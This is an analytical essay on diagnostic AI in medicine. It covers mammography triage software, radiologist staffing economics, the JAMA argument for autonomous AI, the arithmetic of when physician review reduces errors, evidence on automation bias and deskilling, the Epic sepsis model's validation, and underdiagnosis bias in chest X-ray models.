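| Both | 95 | 11.3 | 99.89% |

The advertised 99.97% is close to the value for cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it probably leaves out those that radiologists also missed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), Larsen, Lee and colleagues tested a newer version of Transpara on nearly the same mammograms. Among the low-risk ones, cancers found at screening fell to 1.2 per 10,000, but total cancers were still 9.6 per 10,000. ScreenPoint Medical itself gives a lower figure in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), where it estimates that the value in the Swedish trial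 would exceed 99.8%. It also states there that regulators have not cleared Transpara to rule out cancer by itself.

About 10 in 10,000 Norwegian women with a low-risk result had cancer. As with the chest X-rays that ChestLink clears, the harm from no longer reading these scans depends on how many of those cancers radiologists would have found. In Norway, that was between 1 and 4 per 10,000 women with a low-risk result. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *Breast AI Research Portfolio*, about 70% of a typical screening population is low risk. If radiologists stopped reading low-risk scans, a hospital system that screens 100,000 women a year would miss roughly 9 to 28 cancers that two radiologists would have caught. American hospitals normally use one radiologist, who would have caught fewer.

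The same confusion may explain the claim that software is better than people. American radiologists miss about 8 cancers per 10,000 mammograms, according to PR Newswire's *Transpara Improves Cancer Detection by Decreasing False Negative Cancers*. The figure of three probably leaves out these missed cancers, which may be why it looks much better than eight.

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a fairer comparison by testing Transpara and radiologists on the same 26,693 digital mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*, both had a negative predictive value of 99.9% when the software cleared only low-risk scans. At that setting, the software flagged 41.8% of the scans, which radiologists would still have to read under Katz's plan. The flagged scans included 94% of the cancers, while radiologists who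 read every scan found 88.6%. If radiologists read only the flagged scans, as accurately as before, they would find between 82.6% and 88.6% of the cancers, depending on how many cancers in the cleared scans they would have caught.

A Spanish trial called AITIC came closest to testing Katz's idea. The software cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the others with its help. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* reports that radiologists read only 36% of the scans, and that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with Suhail's prediction of immediate deaths, but they don't show that New York could do the same, because two radiologists read every scan the software did not clear.

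### What pushes hospitals towards software

In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists reported that demand for CT and MRI scans rose by about 8% in 2024, while the number of radiologists to read them rose by less than 5%. In the United States, Christensen and colleagues at the Neiman Health Policy Institute projected in 2025 that imaging would grow by 17% to 27% by 2055, depending on the type of scan, and the number of radiologists by about 26%. On those figures, the current American shortage would continue but not get much worse.

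The Royal College estimated that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024. Health services there spent £325 million that year on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to make up for the shortage, and almost a million scan results in England still took more than a month.

High pay makes physicians' jobs a target for replacement by software. Mousa (2025) reports in *Works in Progress* that American radiologists earn an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose roughly 36% over the same decade, so the real increase was about 9%.

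The savings may also be smaller than Katz suggested. Katz used to run Los Angeles County's public health system. Its head of radiology, Jack Brunner, said that radiologists and their colleagues account for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, and the system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Savings on that scale would still matter to a hospital like Scott's if it barely breaks even.

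Payment rules affect who wants replacement and who wants assistance. Medicare and most private insurers pay American radiologists a fee for each scan they interpret. A private practice that reads twice as fast can earn nearly twice as much, but only if a physician interprets every scan. It therefore gains from assistive software and has little reason to want an autonomous system. In 2026, Medicare increased the pressure to read faster by cutting the physician-work part of the fee for most such services by 2.5%, on the assumption that physicians had become more efficient. A radiologist now has to read about 2.6% more scans to earn the same amount from that part of the fee. A public system with a largely fixed income, like the one in Los Angeles, can gain only by spending less. That may be why the strongest support at the Crain's forum came from public and safety-net hospitals.

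Vendors can charge more for software that works without a physician. Suppose a radiologist's time costs a hospital $30 per scan. Software that halves the reading time is worth at most $15 per scan to the hospital, while software that makes the reading unnecessary is worth up to $30. Investors have put large sums into companies that hope to earn this money. Rock Health counted $6.4 billion of investment in American digital health in the first half of 2025. Companies that use AI received 62% of it, though many of them sell note-taking or billing tools.

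Equipment makers also benefit from long contracts. *Catholic Health Inks $500M Care Alliance with GE HealthCare* (Pennic, 2026) describes a ten-year deal for more than 1,300 imaging and AI-enabled technologies on Long Island. The deal averages $50 million a year, but that figure includes scanners, so it does not show how much the hospitals are paying for AI.

### Jobs, tasks and vacancies

Katz spoke of replacing radiologists, but his plan would replace only one of their tasks, reading scans. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) followed radiologists in three Vancouver hospitals and found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included procedures, teaching and discussions with other physicians.

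If a department's ten radiologists spend 15% of their time on mammograms and software takes over 60% of that reading, it frees 9% of their time, or slightly less than one post. A department with an unfilled post can stop advertising it, and nobody loses a job. If the department is fully staffed and its workload grows by 5% a year, the extra work fills the freed time in less than two years. Only a fully staffed department with a steady workload could dismiss someone without adding to the others' work.

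A hospital that stops recruiting radiologists because it has bought software can still harm patients, since fewer radiologists are available when the software fails or an unusual case comes in. It is also harder to tell whether the software replaced anyone, because no one was dismissed.

In July the New York State Nurses Association blamed AI for 12 layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

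### Why Mayo hired radiologists and iKang cut them

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, said people should stop training radiologists because software would soon do better. Demand for radiologists grew instead. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% in ten years. Hinton told the newspaper in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

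Gong and colleagues contrast this with iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 check-up centres and reads 7 to 8 million images a year. Each centre used to have two or three radiologists, who worked separately and read only the scans taken there. iKang began testing AI in 2021 and had introduced it at every centre by 2025. The software now marks suspicious areas, then a radiologist reads the whole scan and makes the decision. Most of this reading has moved to 16 regional centres.

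iKang cut its radiologists from about 400 to 160. It mostly kept the experienced ones with good records, raised their pay, and introduced bonuses for extra reading and penalties for errors. The number of radiologists a company needs is roughly

$$\text{radiologists} = \frac{\text{scans per year} \times \text{time per scan}}{\text{reading time per radiologist per year}}$$

iKang estimates that the software halved the time per scan. With the number of scans unchanged, that would reduce 400 radiologists to 200. The other 40 posts probably disappeared because the regional centres could share out work that had been uneven between branches, and because the remaining radiologists read more. Each now handles about 50,000 images a year, compared with 20,000 before.

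Workload growth is one likely reason the outcomes at Mayo and iKang differed. iKang's workload stayed level, so any time saved left it with more staff than it needed. If a hospital's scans double while the time per scan halves, it needs as many radiologists as before. Mayo needed more radiologists, so its workload must have grown faster than any time savings from software.

The jobs were also different. iKang's radiologists read X-rays and CT scans of people having routine check-ups, most of them through their employers, and another physician combined the findings into the final report. Their work was much closer to pure image reading than the work in Vancouver. Mayo treats patients with complicated illnesses, whose scans take more interpretation and discussion.

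Neither case isolates the effect of AI. Mayo may have hired radiologists because the whole clinic was growing, and Semafor's explanation that AI increased demand for radiologists by making them more effective is only one possibility. At iKang, moving the work to regional centres would have eliminated some posts even without software. The evidence that quality improved comes mainly from the company, which says that complaints fell by about half, from a small base. But iKang shows that a company can cut 60% of its radiologists while a physician still reads every scan. Assistive systems can therefore threaten jobs too, especially those in which young radiologists gain experience.

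### Where there is no radiologist to replace

The argument for letting software work alone is strongest where no physician is available to read the scan. Suppose 50 of the people X-rayed at a clinic have tuberculosis, and the software detects 45 of them. If nobody else can read the X-rays, all 45 would otherwise have gone undetected. In a city hospital where a radiologist would have detected 48 out of 50, replacing her with the software leaves three more people untreated.

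The World Health Organization accepted this argument in 2021, when it recommended allowing software to replace human readers in screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The evidence was good. In Dhaka, Qin and colleagues (2021) tested five programs on X-rays from almost 24,000 people, and all five did better than the local radiologists. Patients whose X-rays look suspicious then have a sputum test, which corrects most false alarms but does not help people whom the software wrongly clears.

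New York has radiologists, so Katz's version of the argument depends on how many women miss screening because nobody is free to read their mammograms. Faster reading will not bring in women who stay away because they can't take time off work or are afraid of the result. Software also cannot perform the biopsy or treat the cancer.

Hospitals can sometimes improve access without removing the physician. iKang sends scans from small cities such as Yinchuan to specialists in Xi'an, who have more experience than the local radiologists who used to read them. This requires a good connection and enough specialists somewhere in the country, which many poor countries do not have.

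### What patients and nurses want

Most patients with access to a radiologist want to keep one. In a survey of 518 mammography patients at a Texas medical centre (Ozcan et al., 2025), about 71% wanted AI as a second reader, while only 4.4% accepted a reading by AI alone. Opinions depend on the task and on how researchers describe it. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, but 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening.

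Evidence about nurses is weaker. National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in 2024, and 60% disagreed that their employer would put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union campaigns on this issue, and nurses who were already worried may have been more likely to answer.

The Texas patients were choosing between AI alone and a reading that included a radiologist. They might have answered differently if the alternative to AI had been a wait of several months or no reading at all.

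## Does a physician's review make an AI system safer?

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once software is good enough, a physician who corrects it will usually make it worse. Most people assume instead that a physician makes software safer because she can catch its mistakes.

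### The argument in JAMA

The essay's argument has four steps:

1. Language models already match or beat physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skills.
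3. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
4. AI alone is therefore likely to give the best care in these tasks. The essay expects it to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from written cases and actors, like the direct comparisons of AI with physicians described earlier. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes one exception with real patients, a 2023 randomised trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosis. The essay also concedes that a few studies since 2024 found physicians as good as AI or better,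 including on cases with unusual features.

The third step matters most because even if software outperforms physicians, a hospital could keep them as a safety check unless their review itself does harm.

Two of the four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, stand to gain if regulators accept the argument. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company that Neal runs. The other two authors are at the University of Pennsylvania, Emanuel as a bioethicist and Baker-Butler as a research fellow. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing the piece. The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't make the third step false.

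### How many right answers can a reviewer afford to spoil?

Suppose the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and a physician reviews all of them. She corrects a share $c$ of its errors, but she also changes a share $o$ of its right answers to wrong ones. The error rate after her review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o$$

The first term is the errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. Her review lowers the error rate only if

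$$ec > (1-e)\,o$$

Suppose software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, or 10%, and a physician who reviews its answers corrects 30 of those errors. If she also overrules 5% of the 900 right answers, she adds 45 errors, for a total of 115, or 11.5%, which is worse than the software alone. If she overrules only 2%, she adds 18, for a total of 88, or 8.8%. Her review reduces errors only if she overrules fewer than 30 of the 900 right answers, or 3.3%.

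That limit gets much stricter as the software improves:

| Software's error rate | Most right answers she can spoil, if she corrects 30% of errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% |

In the last row, the software makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases and the physician corrects three of them. Her review reduces the total number of errors only if she changes fewer than three of the 9,990 correct answers to wrong ones. Emanuel made a similar point when he told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that physicians correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time would be more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

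But $c$ and $o$ can change along with $e$. A physician who notices that the software is almost never wrong will probably overrule it less often. If she never overrules it, $c$ and $o$ are both zero, and her review wastes time without harming anyone. Only experiments can show whether physicians are as careful as the formula requires a reviewer of very good software to be.

Physicians can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have corrected it. This lowers $c$ and makes the review useless. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a program's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, which raises $o$ and makes the review harmful. Medical Economics reports that, according to the essay, about 75% of studies found such aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The third step of the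 argument therefore holds only if physicians overrule the software too often, because if they only trusted it too much, they would do about as well as the software alone.

### Some errors do more harm than others

The formula counts every error equally, so it can give the wrong answer about safety. Suppose the software decides which patients with chest pain can go home. The physician who changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones adds 45 errors and removes 30, which makes the system less accurate. But she makes it much safer if the 30 were patients with heart attacks whom the software would have sent home, and the 45 are healthy people who now spend a night in hospital.

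With $H_c$ for the average harm of an error she corrects and $H_o$ for the average harm of an error she adds, review reduces harm if

$$e\,c\,H_c > (1-e)\,o\,H_o$$

In this example, her review does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are on average more than 1.5 times as harmful as those she adds. Review can also do more harm than good even when it reduces the number of errors. The physician who wrongly overrides only 2% of right answers lowers the error rate to 8.8%, but if she prevents 30 unnecessary nights in hospital and sends 18 people home with heart attacks, the patients would have been better off without her review.

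A hospital therefore needs to know which errors reviewers catch as well as how many. Most of the experiments below report only accuracy.

### What physicians do when the software is wrong

Older experiments gave rough estimates of both numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that they would trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

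The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment, and the last two apply the formula to them.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was wrong ($c$) | Wrong when it was right ($o$) | Errors after review, software wrong 30% of the time | Errors after review, software wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% | 26% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% | 24% |
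| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% | 21% |

Only the very experienced radiologists would improve on software that was wrong 30% of the time, and only slightly. None would improve on software that was wrong 10% of the time. These results may support the *JAMA* essay less strongly than they appear to, because the test counted any difference in category as an error, including small ones that might not change what happens to the patient. The radiologists might also overrule a better program less often. I would not use the table to predict error rates in a real clinic, but it shows that experience helps a lot with catching errors and only a little with leaving right answers alone.

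Advice from people can mislead physicians too. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate however it was labelled. Replacing the software with a colleague who gives an opinion first would not remove the problem.

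A newer trial suggests that bias explains only a small part of why reviewers miss errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without AI, in random order. The AI was wrong in 120 readings. The pathologist reached the right diagnosis in 26 of them, which makes $c$ 21.7%, and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. Only 12 readings were right without the AI and wrong with it.

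Most of the samples that the software got wrong were also difficult for people. Warning pathologists about automation bias could have helped with at most 12 of the errors. The other 81 needed someone with more skill or more information, such as another stain or a genetic test.

In August 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reported on 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with an LLM. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when the LLM was right, and kept 64.6% of their right answers when the LLM was wrong.

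These percentages depend on the physician's first answer, so they are not $c$ and $o$, but they can be converted with two assumptions. Suppose physicians start out right in half of the cases the LLM gets wrong, and wrong in 20% of the cases it gets right. Then, if they change their minds only when the LLM disagrees with them,

$$c = 0.5 \times 0.646 = 32\%, \qquad o = 0.2 \times (1 - 0.643) = 7\%$$

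With these values, review helps only if the LLM is wrong more than about 18% of the time. If physicians were initially wrong in only 5% of the cases the LLM gets right, $o$ would be under 2%, and that threshold would fall to about 5%. The physician's own skill therefore matters as much as her attitude to the software.

Citations made physicians trust the LLM more whether or not it was right. When its advice came with a supporting citation, the share of physicians who switched to a correct answer rose from 34% to 77%, but the share who resisted a wrong answer fell from 92% to 35%.

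### Is the team better than the software alone?

A physician can do better with software than without it and still do worse than the software alone. Studies often test only whether the physician improves. That is the right question for a hospital that has to keep physicians in charge, but the *JAMA* essay asks whether a physician using the software also does better than the software alone.

The essay's main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it mostly covers software from before today's language models. It reports differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. Human-AI teams did better than humans alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g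 = -0.23$).

The second result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When humans were better than the AI, the team beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments in the analysis gave people the same kind of help with different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
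| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. With hotel reviews, people did little better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the software.

The average result supports the third step of the argument, but results varied enormously between experiments. Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine. Many others used students or online workers, who had no training in the task and faced no consequences for being wrong.

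The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues (September 2026), found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. Among studies that showed people the AI's explanation, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback ($g = -0.31$) and probably did better when there was ($g = 0.30$, though the uncertainty range includes zero). No study had randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

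In a hospital, feedback often arrives late or never. An emergency physician who overrules the software and sends a patient home may not hear that the patient was treated for a heart attack at another hospital a week later. Physicians have years of practice that the participants lacked, but practice without feedback may not teach them when to trust a program.

Medical studies support a weaker claim than the essay's third step. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics cites, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, which does not mean that the teams did worse.

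Trials of language models have had similar results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, even though the model did well by itself. In their 2025 trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform the model alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

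TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that, on the five written cases where o1-preview beat physicians, o1-preview also scored 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4 alone and 41.9 points higher than physicians using GPT-4. The physicians using GPT-4 therefore scored within a point of GPT-4 alone, so overall they neither improved nor worsened its answers in these cases. If that held in practice, the case for dropping physician review would rest on its cost rather than on harm to patients.

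Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence of harm comes from real patients. In their reply to a critic, which appears in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), they cite a 2025 study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 online urgent care visits. An AI interviewed each patient by chat and recommended treatment, then a physician with access to those recommendations saw the patient and chose the treatment. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' decisions.

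That is an important result, but the study did not establish whether the physicians looked at the AI's recommendations. If many of them didn't, the study compares AI with physicians, and we can learn little from it about review. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that most complaints were simple respiratory and urinary ones, that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and that the reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the AI. A fairer test would randomly assign patients to the AI's decision or to a physician's revision of it, and compare the health of the two groups.

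### What a physician at the bedside can add

In most of these experiments, the physician had the same information as the software, so she could correct it only by reasoning better. On a ward, she can also see that the patient is grey and sweating, or ask for information the software lacks. That should raise $c$, perhaps by a lot, but experiments that use written cases can't measure the increase.

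Robert Wachter, the head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often outperform physicians when it has a well-chosen set of facts, and that physicians may then hinder it. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves, because they usually don't know which details matter. He cites a 2026 Oxford study in which an AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received the full written case.

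Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's illness from a script. One of them turned "the worst headache" of the patient's life into a "bad headache", which a real patient would be less likely to do. This objection is reasonable, but frightened or confused patients leave things out too. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also point out that Google's AMIE did better than physicians at drawing out actors' medical histories. An actor knows the history and will give it when asked, unlike many patients in an emergency department.

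Wachter also thinks people underestimate the parts of a physician's job other than diagnosis. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he compares physicians to doormen, who were supposed to disappear when buildings got automatic doors but still take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while American physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. A hospital could let software choose the treatment and still have a physician explain it, so the value of a physician's other work is not a reason to let her override the software.

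### Do physicians lose the skill they need for checking?

A reviewer can catch errors only while she can still do the task herself. Deskilling, or losing a skill by relying on a tool that does the task, would lower $c$ over time, even if the review worked well at first.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres, which began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

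The researchers think that endoscopists had grown used to the software pointing out polyps and looked less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so other changes could explain the result, such as later patients having fewer adenomas or endoscopists being busier. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. After AI was introduced, the detection rate with it was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate without it. Since AI usually increases detection, this could mean that the patients were different, or that the endoscopists had lost more skill than the software could make up for.

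Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss of skill. The endoscopists might recover within a week of working without the software. A better study would randomly assign some to use AI and others not to, then periodically test both groups without it.

Emanuel and his co-authors cite deskilling as one reason that AI will pull further ahead of physicians, while professional bodies cite it as a reason to make physicians keep practising. But Emanuel also told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled physicians who can work without AI when a power failure or cyberattack shuts down the computers. If software made the daily decisions alone, those physicians would get even less practice than they would by reviewing its work.

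*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, was less worried. He once feared that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong, but over 15 to 20 years the newer methods improved enough to handle many of those complications. Losing a skill matters less if the tool improves enough to handle its own failures.

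### What the medical associations say

The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in the same week as the essay, names five lasting responsibilities of physicians: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and advancing the profession. It argues that physicians must weigh competing risks and fit decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals, and must keep enough independent expertise to do so. The AMA accepts that some tasks will pass to technology and wants physicians to help decide which ones.

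The framework offers no evidence that physicians' review reduces errors, so it doesn't answer the essay's central claim. It is mainly an argument about who should make decisions and take responsibility for them. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, asked Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. He has also objected that many of the studies were simulations or unblinded, and that some don't support the essay's conclusion.

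The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly holds that AI should not replace physician decision-making (ACP, 2024). According to Medical Xpress (2024), the College also wanted physicians to remain able to make decisions without AI in case it becomes unavailable. In an ethics paper published on 31 August 2026, the College argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients or form a therapeutic relationship with them, and warns that trainees are especially at risk of losing skills, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

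The College asks physicians to use independent judgement instead of deferring to the AI. In the formula, this should raise $c$, but it may also raise $o$. The advice makes care safer only if physicians can tell which of the AI's answers to doubt.

The physician Sumant Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Drawing on medicine's experience with quality improvement, he points out that hospitals have often improved a process that was easy to measure without improving patients' health. Most studies in which AI beats physicians measure processes, such as taking a history or following a guideline. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the records without a clear effect on treatment failure.

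This objection also applies to the evidence for keeping physicians in the loop, because a reviewer who corrects a diagnosis on paper has not necessarily helped the patient. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and says that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding it back.

### Other ways to divide the work

A hospital does not have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing.

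Alternatively, the physician can record her own answer before she sees the software's, so that she can't anchor on its advice. A third person then settles any disagreement. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often outperforms either alone.

Suppose the software is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the physician on 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 2% of cases and they disagree in 26%. An arbitrator who is right in 85% of the disagreements adds errors in 3.9% of cases, for a total of 5.9%. But if both tend to err on the same hard cases, as in the lung trial, they might both be wrong in 6% of cases and disagree in 18%. The total is then 8.7%, only slightly better than the software alone, and an arbitrator who is right in less than 78% of the disagreements makes the result worse than following the software. This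 design is also expensive, because a physician still reads every case and a colleague rereads up to about a quarter of them.

A design that takes less of physicians' time lets the software decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest, as the skin and chest X-ray programs already do. Suppose the software refers 200 of 1,000 patients, and on its own would be wrong about 70 of these and 30 of the other 800. If physicians are wrong about 50 of the referred patients, the total falls from 100 errors to 80, and they have seen only a fifth of the patients. If they are wrong about 80, the total rises to 110. Referral therefore reduces errors only if physicians are more accurate than the software on the referred cases, and it does not correct the 30 errors among the cases the software decides.

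Only three of the more than 100 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed tested a fixed division of work between people and AI. In those three, the teams did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Swedish mammography trial, in which software decided how many radiologists read each scan, is better evidence that a hospital can put human attention where it is most useful.

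A third option is to keep the review but make it harder to overrule the software. In the earlier example, the software made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the physician corrected 30 of them but changed 45 right answers to wrong ones, which raised the total to 115. If a colleague had to approve each change, and approved 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, there would be 24 corrections and 18 new errors. The total would then be 94, slightly fewer than the software made alone, and the colleague would have to look at only 75 cases. These approval rates are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by recording the software's answer, the physician's change and what the patient turned out to have. Telling the physicians the results would also give them the feedback that most of the experiments left out.

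## How do diagnostic systems fail, and who notices?

Diagnostic software rarely fails visibly. When the patients, the scanner or the physicians' habits change, it makes more errors but keeps producing scores and reports. It can also do badly for one group of patients while its average accuracy stays high.

### A sepsis warning that did not travel well

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 the medical records company Epic released a risk score that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

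Epic's own studies of its sepsis model at three sites found an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. The best-known test, by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021, used patients at the University of Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives a sensitivity of 33% among admitted patients and a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, if 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model flags about 23 of them, misses 47 and gives about 170 false alarms.

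Distribution shift, a difference between the patients a model was trained on and those it is used on, is probably part of the explanation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor is another reason. A physician who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning that depends on her order gives her little new information.

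Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To compare the sites, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

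| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did better in hospitals where more patients developed sepsis in the emergency department, and worse in specialist hospitals, where sepsis often develops later in patients with complicated illnesses.

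Even the 60% figure is generous, because it excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model could give a reliable score. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met them within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. If these patients count as cases without a warning, the model caught about 42% of all cases. The study did not measure whether the warnings saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of the model.

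### Whose disease the software misses

Diagnostic errors, like false matches in face recognition, can fall unevenly across groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays totalling 707,626 images and measured how often the models labelled an ill patient "no finding". In the largest collection, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes. The models also gave these groups fewer false alarms, which means they leaned towards calling these patients healthy rather than simply being less accurate for them.

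The pattern did not hold in an image collection from the National Institutes of Health. There, the models missed disease more often in men and in people over 80, though the test set had only 37 normal images from people that old.

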